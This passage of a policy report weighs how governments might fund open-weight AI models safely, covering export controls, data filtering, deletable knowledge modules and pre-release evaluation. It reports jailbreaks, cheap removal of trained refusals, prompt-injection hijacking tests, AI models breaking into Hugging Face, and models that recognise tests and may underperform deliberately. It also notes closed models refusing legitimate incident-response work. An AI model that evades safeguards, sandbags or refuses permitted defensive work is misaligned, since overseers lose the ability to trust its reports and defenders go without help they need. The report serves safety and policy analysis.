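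The bill's effect on open models would depend on what counts as improper. If an American developer's licence allows people to train other models on its outputs, a Chinese company that does so breaks no agreement. A government could require publicly funded developers to forbid this in their licences, but nobody could monitor copies running in China. The ban would also stop American universities and start-ups from using a method that makes training cheaper, unless it applied only to certain foreign companies.

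### Sanctions on open-weight laboratories

American officials have also discussed acting directly against the Chinese laboratories that publish open models. SiliconANGLE reports that Commerce considered adding several of them to the Entity List in 2025. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans can send to a company, so on its own it does little to stop them from downloading what the company has published. Z.ai is already on the list, and American coding platforms still use its models. SiliconANGLE says that the Entity List proposal would have effectively banned American companies from using these laboratories' models without a licence, but Z.ai's case suggests otherwise.

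A Just Security article suggests using a different power that lets Commerce restrict foreign information technology that threatens national security. Commerce used it in 2024 to ban products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and in 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. It could also stop American companies from hosting certain Chinese models or sending users' requests to Chinese services. The article favours testing the models first and publishing the results, because a ban without evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

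Financial sanctions could affect some uses of open weights because of their licences. Kimi K3's licence requires a company that offers models as a service and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. If US sanctions prohibited dealings with Moonshot, a large American cloud company could not lawfully sign that agreement. A researcher running a downloaded copy would not need the agreement, though sanctions might create other legal risks.

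Restrictions on Chinese models would probably increase demand for American ones, and so strengthen the case for funding them. But the restrictions could also make public grants less productive, because many small projects start from Chinese models. If the government banned the use of a Qwen model after a developer had received a $100,000 grant to adapt it, the developer might have to repeat the work with another base model. A funder could guard against this by checking the legal status of base models when it awards the grant, and by paying for the extra work if the rules change.

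### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act is the closest Congress has come to a compute mandate. To get a licence to export restricted chips to China or another country of concern, a company would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American buyers first and had no backlog of American orders. This priority would have applied to American buyers whether or not they published weights. The seller would still have chosen which American orders to fill first and charged the market price.

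Supporters tried to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2026. It had support from both parties, but Nvidia opposed it and Congress removed it from the final bill, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another chip bill, the AI Overwatch Act, by 42 votes to 2. It would let Congress block some export licences, but a seller whose sale to China was blocked would not have to offer the chips to an American buyer.

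BIS adopted part of the same idea in its January rule on the H200. A seller that wants case-by-case review must certify that its exports to China will not delay existing or new orders from customers in the United States. It must also certify that making the chips will not use factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for American users. These requirements give American buyers priority, but they bind only sellers that seek a licence under the rule.

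Open-weight developers would have gained from the GAIN AI Act only when chips were scarce. Suppose a seller has 100,000 chips and orders for 30,000 from China and 90,000 from Americans, including 1,000 for an open-weight laboratory. If the seller shares the chips in proportion to orders, the laboratory gets about 833. If Americans have priority, it gets all 1,000. If American orders rise to 150,000, the laboratory gets about 556 chips without priority and 667 with it. In practice, the seller might favour its largest customers and give the laboratory none.

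Most open-weight developers also rent chips, so the cloud companies would have received the priority. These developers would have benefited only if the extra chips made renting cheaper or easier. They would have competed for those chips with closed-weight companies that could pay more.

Congress could have changed this by creating a second priority for buyers who promised to publish their weights. Sellers would then have needed a way to verify the promise, and the government would have needed a penalty for buyers who used the chips but kept their models closed. The promise would also have conflicted with safety testing unless the law allowed a developer to withhold a model that failed.

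The November restrictions on renting may help American open-weight developers more than a place in the queue for public compute would. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand. It also cites an index on which the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. A laboratory renting 1,000 of these chips for 60 days would save about $760,000 at the lower price. Prices may have fallen for other reasons, and closed developers can also rent at the lower prices.

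## Misuse and the safeguards that survive release

Export rules cannot keep a published model from anyone, so protection against misuse has to come from the model itself or from people who defend against attacks. Most safeguards that AI companies use today are outside the model and work only because the company runs the service.

### What stays with the developer

A closed developer can monitor requests, filter out dangerous questions and answers, close a user's account and, if necessary, withdraw the model. These controls only work when users reach the model through the developer's machines. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation running an open-weight model itself has to handle access control, logging, monitoring and enforcement. Criminals have no reason to take on this work, even if legitimate users such as hospitals may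 do it carefully.

| Protection | Where it operates | What happens on a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer's service | They stop |
| Filters on requests and answers | A separate program beside the model | They work only if the user installs them |
| Repairs and withdrawal | The developer's service | The user can keep the old version |
| Trained refusals | The weights | The user can remove them cheaply |
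| Unlearning, which suppresses knowledge after training | The weights | A little further training can bring the knowledge back |
| Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training | The weights | The knowledge stays missing until someone supplies it |

Filters are still useful to companies that host open models for the public. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A host could run it beside a publicly funded model and stop many casual misusers, but someone with a private copy of the model could leave the filter out.

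Closed models have serious weaknesses too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developers can still fix these weaknesses.

Some safeguards protect the user, who has no reason to remove them. One is resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, hoping that an AI assistant will read and obey them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. The model also held out longer than other open models against attacks that an automated system kept improving, though not as long as the American closed models. If a funder pays for resistance to hijacking, most users will keep it.

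### Tests of refusals

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 also examined whether the model would help an attacker. In one test, CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

The model behaved differently when the task looked like ordinary technical work. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack on a known software flaw over as many as 300 steps, and it never refused. An attacker who leaves out the criminal purpose may therefore get help without changing the model.

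GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test is better evidence of the model's willingness to answer than of how much it would help someone make a weapon. CAISI ran the American models with their outer filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, because that is how users would get them. It did not test copies modified to remove refusals, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be.

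The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, The Next Web reports. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, but such refusals would also hinder legitimate security research. SaferAI's harsher finding on GLM-5.2 is compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's hacking tasks were more like CAISI's technical tasks than its openly malicious requests.

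An April 2026 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 estimated the cost of removing its refusals. Researchers from Brown University, the Anthropic Fellows Program and several other institutions compared the model with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 in tests covering weapons, hacking, political censorship and alignment. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, Kimi K2.5 had dual-use abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, but refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

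*Kimi K2.5*, a summary of the evaluation, reports that one tester then cut the model's refusal rate from 100 per cent to 5 per cent with less than $500 of compute and about ten hours' work, while the model kept its core abilities. The 100 per cent presumably refers to a set of requests that the original model always refused. At the October price, $500 rents one H100 chip for about 180 hours, a tiny fraction of the compute used in a large training run. A grant that pays for better refusals therefore adds little protection against a determined user.

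The problem persists in newer models. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts without altering the weights. The simple techniques they used failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. They removed documents about dual-use biology from some of the training sets.

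The full filter works in two stages. First, a simple program searches each document for terms on a list that a language model compiled from scientific papers. More than 90 per cent of documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look and go straight into the training set. A small AI classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier used about 0.83 per cent as much compute as the training itself. The whole job took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $8,000 at the October price.

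They also tried skipping the classifier and removing every document flagged by the first filtering stage. This discarded about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage of training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the original questions right, so the researchers removed those that models could guess without reading the question. They also used a version in which the model could not compare the possible answers. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

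O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, in up to 10,000 steps. Existing safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted substantially throughout. Further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

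The longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker could easily run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than chips. The biology set they used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and genuinely dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of this material an attacker would need.

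A filtered model can still use a fact it has not learned when someone gives it a document containing that fact. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied documents together. The harm may be limited when a simple web search finds the document, because a person could have read it without the model. But a model that explains and connects difficult papers could still help someone who would not understand them alone.

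These were also small models, trained to answer questions rather than to act as assistants, and far less capable than today's best open models. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI used a similar method on a larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, filtering hazardous biosecurity material from its training data. The model still came close to OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology questions. But OpenAI has given few details of the filter, and the closed model may have had one too, so this result cannot show how much difference filtering made.

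### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering training data so that a model cannot help a terrorist with virology may also make the model less useful to a vaccine researcher. A developer could train both a filtered and an unfiltered model, but that would roughly double the cost of training.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get both versions from a single training run. The research company AE Studio developed the method, called GRAM, with Anthropic. For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of artificial neurons to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, it can use its general knowledge to predict the text, but the training mostly changes the virology neurons. After training, the developer can delete those neurons, which removes most of what the model learned from the papers.

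In the first experiment, which used children's stories, GRAM could remove a chosen topic, such as aliens, almost as completely as if the model had never seen a story about it. The second used models with 800 million parameters, trained on general text and on four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Each subject made up only about 0.25 per cent of the training data. Turning the four modules on or off in different combinations gives 16 versions of one model.

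Roland and colleagues measured success with a compute ratio. A model scores 1 on a subject if it predicts text about it as well as a normal model does after a full training run, and 0.5 if it does only as well as the normal model did halfway through. Deleting a module lowered this score about as much as filtering the data did, and the model stayed close to normal on general text.

The hardest test of GRAM was an attempt to restore the deleted abilities by training on malicious data. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while a model that had "unlearned" the material after normal training regained almost all of them. GRAM also handled missing labels better than filtering, which matters because nobody can label every document on the internet correctly. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data, the filter let unlabelled dangerous text through as ordinary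 text, whereas GRAM still directed much of that learning to the correct module.

In seven models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the larger models lost more of their ability in the sensitive subject relative to their normal ability, but they still performed better in it than the smaller models. Suppose a small model has a compute ratio of 0.3 for virology, and a model trained with 100 times as much compute has a ratio of 0.1. The larger model performs on virology like a normal model of its size after a tenth of its training, which still takes ten times the compute used to train the small model.

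*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. The experiments measured how well models predict text, and results on real tasks could differ. No one has worked out how to turn a GRAM model into a useful assistant without weakening the separation.

This method could give a public funder both a model to publish and a more capable version for approved researchers from one training run. The developer would have to delete the sensitive modules before release, because users could turn a disabled module back on. It would also have to guard the complete version like a closed model. If the funder wants only the public version, filtering the training data is simpler and better tested, and it offers similar protection provided the developer can identify most of the dangerous data.

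### Why hacking is harder to remove

Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and persistence, and a model without those abilities would be of little use to software developers. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

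Z.ai's recent models show how much hacking ability a developer can add after pre-training. The company said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 completed none of the long, multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 later completed a few, a change that a funder checking only the pre-training data would have missed.

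GRAM reduced a small model's ability to predict text about cybersecurity, but nobody has shown that it can make a model unable to break into computers while keeping it good at programming.

### Attack and defence

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders benefit at least as much as attackers, and their best example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company had to analyze more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Closed models refused the work because their providers could not tell an attacker from someone responding to an attack, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the AI-assisted investigation took hours instead of the usual days.

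GLM-5.2 was useful here partly because of the permissiveness that CAISI and SaferAI criticised. A funder that required an open model to refuse all work with attack code would deny defenders this use, and attackers could still remove the refusals.

The largest measured benefit to defenders came from a closed model, Mythos Preview. About 200 vetted organisations used it to find thousands of flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and 271 in an early version of Firefox, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Defenders can therefore benefit greatly without public weights. But a programme for 200 organisations leaves out most hospitals and small businesses, and the government can interrupt access, as it did with Mythos 5.

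Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos's point is strongest for organisations with old equipment and few technical staff. Delangue's is more convincing for software companies that can fix a flaw once and send the fix to everyone. Open models also bring risks for the defenders who use them. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular.

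Evidence of actual misuse is much weaker than evidence that misuse is possible. CAISI, SaferAI and the evaluators of Kimi K2.5 measured what models would do when asked, and Fasano and colleagues used simulations. The attack on Hugging Face was real, but OpenAI's closed models carried it out. The clearest established harm from open models is still the fake sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues discussed in 2024. A low number of recorded attacks would be only limited reassurance, because companies with closed models can search their logs for misuse, while developers of open models have no logs from copies that other people run privately.

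Defences against biological threats take longer to deploy than software repairs. A software company can copy a finished repair to millions of computers at almost no cost, although some users will install it late. Against a new virus, people may have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine, then deliver it dose by dose. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei warned that defence would take years and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

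An attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model's answers cannot fully replace. The questions O'Brien and colleagues used test factual knowledge, and a high score does not prove that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work. The chance of such an attack is very uncertain, but a funder has good reason to be more cautious about biology than about hacking, because a mistake would be much harder to repair. Filtering also appears to work best in biology.

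### What a funder could require during training

A funder that wants a biology filter has to ask for it before pre-training starts. Filtering would use little compute. If it took the same 0.83 per cent share of the hypothetical 90-day run on 10,000 chips, it would use about 180,000 chip-hours, worth roughly $490,000 at $2.74 an hour. The share would probably be lower for a large model, because the compute the classifier needs depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model being trained. The developer would also have to pay biologists to decide what to remove and to check the results.

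The loss of useful ability could matter more. O'Brien and colleagues found no decline outside biology, but they deliberately erred toward removing too much, so a similar filter could weaken a scientific project such as OMAI's work on proteins. The funder could limit this loss by filtering only the most dangerous topics and having a public laboratory offer approved researchers a version of the model that can look up the removed papers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for closed models.

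Filtering also complicates full openness. A project like Ai2's can publish the text it kept and explain how the filter works, but publishing the documents it removed would give an attacker a convenient collection of material for further training. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out. The funder could let independent reviewers inspect such documents in private.

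Small grants usually pay for work on an existing model, so the developer has no control over the original training data. Unlearning is a poor substitute for filtering that data, since a little further training can reverse it. The funder could ask developers of biology tools to start from a filtered base model, and could use public compute to train one if no good one exists. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that public research of this kind is rare because it is slow and expensive. Public compute would remove part of that obstacle.

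To limit hacking misuse, a funder could restrict training that specifically teaches a model to build attacks. This might slow the growth of dangerous abilities, but it would also make the model less useful for finding flaws and investigating break-ins, and other people could add the training later. The alternative is to give defenders the model first. Z.ai delayed publication of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A funder could require a longer delay, such as 90 days. But AISI found that open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. Ninety days is a large part of that gap, so the funded model might no longer be competitive when the public received it.

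Like other grant conditions, these requirements would do little while equally capable models without them, such as Kimi K3, are free to download. They become valuable when a funded model would be the first open model with a dangerous ability, but the developer has to choose its training data months before anyone knows whether its model will be first.

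## Pre-release evaluation as a condition of public compute

Before training starts, a funder that controls the compute can require a safety test of the finished model, and it can then hold the model until it has the results. But the test has to predict what anyone could do with the weights, including by modifying them. The US government already reviews some AI models before release, but it designed that programme for closed models.

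### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic intelligence, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

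Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", who may receive it well before the public does. An open-weight developer that publishes to everyone on the same day has no such stage unless it creates one, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for publishing a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as "voluntary in form" but notes how extensive a review system it creates. A funding agency that wanted to make grants conditional on testing would have to rely on its own grant-making powers instead of this order. It would also need other tests, because the order's benchmarks measure only hacking. A model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon without reaching the threshold.

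Officials described the finished framework to companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, employees have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several agencies share the work of reviewing it. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

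This exemption spares open developers a month's delay, but some of them dislike it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller and open-source laboratories worry customers will prefer closed models that have the government's approval. Some companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model.

They have had few chances to ask. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, thinks the government may have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).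 A grant programme could likewise keep the test questions secret, so that developers could not train on them, and publish the rules, so that applicants knew what they were accepting.

### The plan to add open models

Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that the framework might extend to open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing this extension. *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a White House official expected the framework to cover open models within a few months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

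The officials worried that if only closed models had official approval, businesses might avoid open models even when they were cheaper, and American companies would have less reason to develop them. But they also worried that a test lasting up to 30 days could hold open developers back.

The administration does not appear to have announced the extension since then. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

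The plan may already be due to take effect. If officials had in mind the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and open models trail by about six months at hacking, the best open models would have reached that level around October. But the open models most likely to have reached it are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to join a voluntary American programme.

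### Testing what an attacker could make

An evaluator of an open-weight model cannot count on filters, monitoring or trained refusals to stop misuse, and so has to estimate what someone with skill, money and bad intentions could do with the model.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model through further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but knows how to train one, can collect specialist data, and has a compute budget of at least $1 million. OpenAI trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

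Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Further training and a web browser made it much better at many of the biology tests. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

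The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Neither the modified model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of the set. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example while searching downloaded code for flaws, but that many attempts on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

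OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3 and only slightly better than other open models, so the company took the results as support for releasing gpt-oss.

The comparison with other open models was uneven, because OpenAI trained only its own model to be dangerous. DeepSeek's model might have improved just as much with the same training, in which case gpt-oss added even less risk than the study suggests. But the study may also have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets, simple tools and, in most tests, harmless stand-ins for the real tasks.

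Z.ai later improved GLM-5.3 through post-training alone, which makes the hacking result less reassuring. Z.ai may have spent far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined, but one team's failure to improve a model at hacking doesn't mean that nobody can.

The study also shows that a funder cannot assume a filter worked just because the developer used one. OpenAI had cut several sets of biology data roughly in half before training gpt-oss. The closed model o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained without the same cut, did about as well in biology. O'Brien and colleagues, who had better results with filtering, removed the dangerous material much more thoroughly.

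OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to publish the model. It used outside tests and advice, but it chose the hypothetical attacker, carried out the attack and made the final decision itself.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. A month later, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

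| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Teams from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each team |
| Company's power over reports | Can require narrow redactions, but has no veto | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. The comparison also makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should, because its other evaluators have less access than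 METR and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements differ from team to team. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at the company for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

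The case for this access is that testing only the finished model is too late for some dangers. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before public release could not have caught the problem. Apollo Research would benefit if more companies hired embedded evaluators, but it is right about the timing.

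A funder of open models would instead use embedded evaluators mainly to check that the developer ran the biology filter, used only the training data it declared, and did not train a second version elsewhere. An open developer has less to lose from giving evaluators this access, since it intends to publish the weights anyway. The main obstacle is cost. Six specialists for four months, at $25,000 a month each, would cost $600,000, which is reasonable for a large training run but far too much for a small university project.

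### An illustrative grant

Suppose a public agency awards a laboratory 10 million H100 chip-hours on a government cluster to train a large open-weight model. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the award is worth $27.4 million. The agency releases the compute in instalments, and an independent evaluator tests the model during training.

| Step | Developer's task | Evaluator's task | Compute released afterwards |
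|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk plan | Declare training data, base models, teacher models and any other machines | Review the plan and propose tests | 2 million chip-hours |
| 2. Small version | Train a trial model | Test it and prepare the simulated attacks | 3 million |
| 3. Checkpoint | Train the full model halfway and save a copy | Test the copy | 3 million |
| 4. Final test | Finish training and hand over the weights | Modify the model and compare it with the best open one | None |
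| 5. Release decision | Comply with the decision | Publish a report without dangerous details | 2 million |

The risk plan lists the capabilities that worry the funder and which test results would lead to which kind of release. If the developer objects, it can withdraw before either side has spent much.

Testing checkpoints during training can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still change the training data. It also shortens the final test, because the evaluator will already have built its attack tools and can mostly repeat the earlier work. The checkpoints need as much security as the finished model, since a stolen checkpoint would have most of the finished model's abilities.

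In the final test, the evaluator examines the model as the developer intends to publish it, then removes its refusals, and then trains it further in hacking and biology. The evaluator does the same with the best available open model, which would correct the main imbalance in OpenAI's study. The agency could use the open model's results for all its grants and so pay for them only once.

The evaluator might need 400,000 chip-hours to test the funded model, worth about $1.1 million. That is near the bottom of the budget range that Wallace and colleagues imagined for an attacker. Staff would add $600,000, bringing the total to $1.7 million, or about 6 per cent of the award's value. The agency should fund the evaluation separately from the award and pay the evaluator the same fee whatever it finds.

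#### From scores to a decision

Suppose the evaluator scores each dangerous ability from 0 to 100, and the risk plan sets a danger line at 60. M is the funded model's score after modification, and B is the best open model's score after the same modification.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| M is below 60 | Publish |
| M is 60 or more, but no higher than B | Usually publish, with written reasons |
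| M is above both, and defenders could be ready within months | Delay, and give defenders early access |
| M is above both, and one removable subject explains the score | Publish a weaker version after a new test |
| M is above both, and neither remedy would work | Offer monitored access on public machines |

The fixed line is necessary because a rule that only compared each new model with the best open one would allow danger to build up. If a model may score up to three points higher, and each new model becomes the standard for the next, the permitted score can rise from 50 to 53, 56, 59 and then 62. All four models would pass, even though the last is over the danger line. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

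Once an unfunded company has published a model that scores 65, a fixed line that blocks release of a funded model scoring 63 protects almost nobody. The agency might still refuse to release the model because it does not want public money to pay for a dangerous tool, but it should give that as its reason.

The scores will also be uncertain. In OpenAI's study, the margins of error on some tests were several points wide. If a model scores 58, give or take 4, its true score could be as high as 62. Since nobody can reverse a release, the agency should probably judge the model by the top of the range. This would hold back some harmless models, so the agency could pay for more testing when a result is close to the cutoff.

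#### Who decides, and who can appeal

The evaluator should measure the danger, and a separate panel should decide what to do about it. The officials who awarded the grant are not well suited to making that decision, because a model that nobody can download will look like a failed project. A panel of security and biology specialists, including at least one member who has developed open models, would have less reason to favour either result. It could publish its reasons without details that would help an attacker.

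A developer should be able to appeal a refusal by claiming that the evaluator made a mistake or by showing that circumstances have changed. If it claims a mistake, a second evaluator would repeat the disputed test. Circumstances might change because another company has published a stronger model or defenders have repaired the relevant software. The panel could also reconsider every refusal after three months, because the best open model changes often.

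The agency also needs a rule for missed deadlines. A fair rule would keep the model private but give the developer more compute for every week the agency is late, so that the agency bears the burden of its delay. This would be fairer than automatic approval, which could let a dangerous model through by accident when evaluators are busy, or automatic refusal, which could let the agency block a model without giving a reason.

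#### If the developer publishes anyway

The best protection is to keep the weights on the government's cluster until the panel approves their release. The developer's staff could work on the model there but could not copy it out. The August framework reportedly uses similar measures during its 30-day review. An agency can restrict copying this way only if the developer trains on public machines. If the agency gives out cloud credits instead, the cloud company would have to agree to enforce the restriction.

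The contract provides a second, weaker protection. A developer that broke it could lose the last 2 million chip-hours, worth $5.5 million, owe the agency $22 million for the rest, and lose the chance of future grants. The last instalment should depend on obeying the decision, not on passing the test, so that a developer whose model fails still has something to lose. But a start-up may not have $22 million, and suing it would not get the weights back.

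The developer would also still know how it trained the model. It could raise money elsewhere and repeat the run, perhaps for less because it would need fewer experiments. The grant would then have paid for much of the knowledge behind a dangerous release. The agency could forbid this in the contract, but it would be hard to stop an employee from using that knowledge at another company.

A general American law against publishing weights could face a free-speech challenge. A developer's promise in return for compute is easier to defend, although American courts also limit the conditions a government may attach to its money. The agency would be safest with a condition that covered only models trained with its help.

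### How the tests could fail

An evaluator can miss an ability because its test is poor or because it never thinks to test for that ability. A second evaluator helps much more with the first problem. If each of two evaluators misses a quarter of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only a sixteenth. But if both use the same list of dangers, they will both miss whatever is not on it. The agency could let the second evaluator choose what to investigate.

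Models increasingly recognise tests. When the AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment test, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports a similar problem with OpenAI's newer models. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users.

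This is a more serious problem for tests of a model's behaviour than for tests of what it can do, because a model can pretend to be obedient but cannot write a working attack program without the ability to do so. A model could still deliberately do badly on a capability test. An evaluator with the weights can make this harder by training the model to succeed at the task, which rewards it for using any ability it was hiding. The worst-case test that open models need therefore also offers some protection against models that hold back, though it is not a guarantee.

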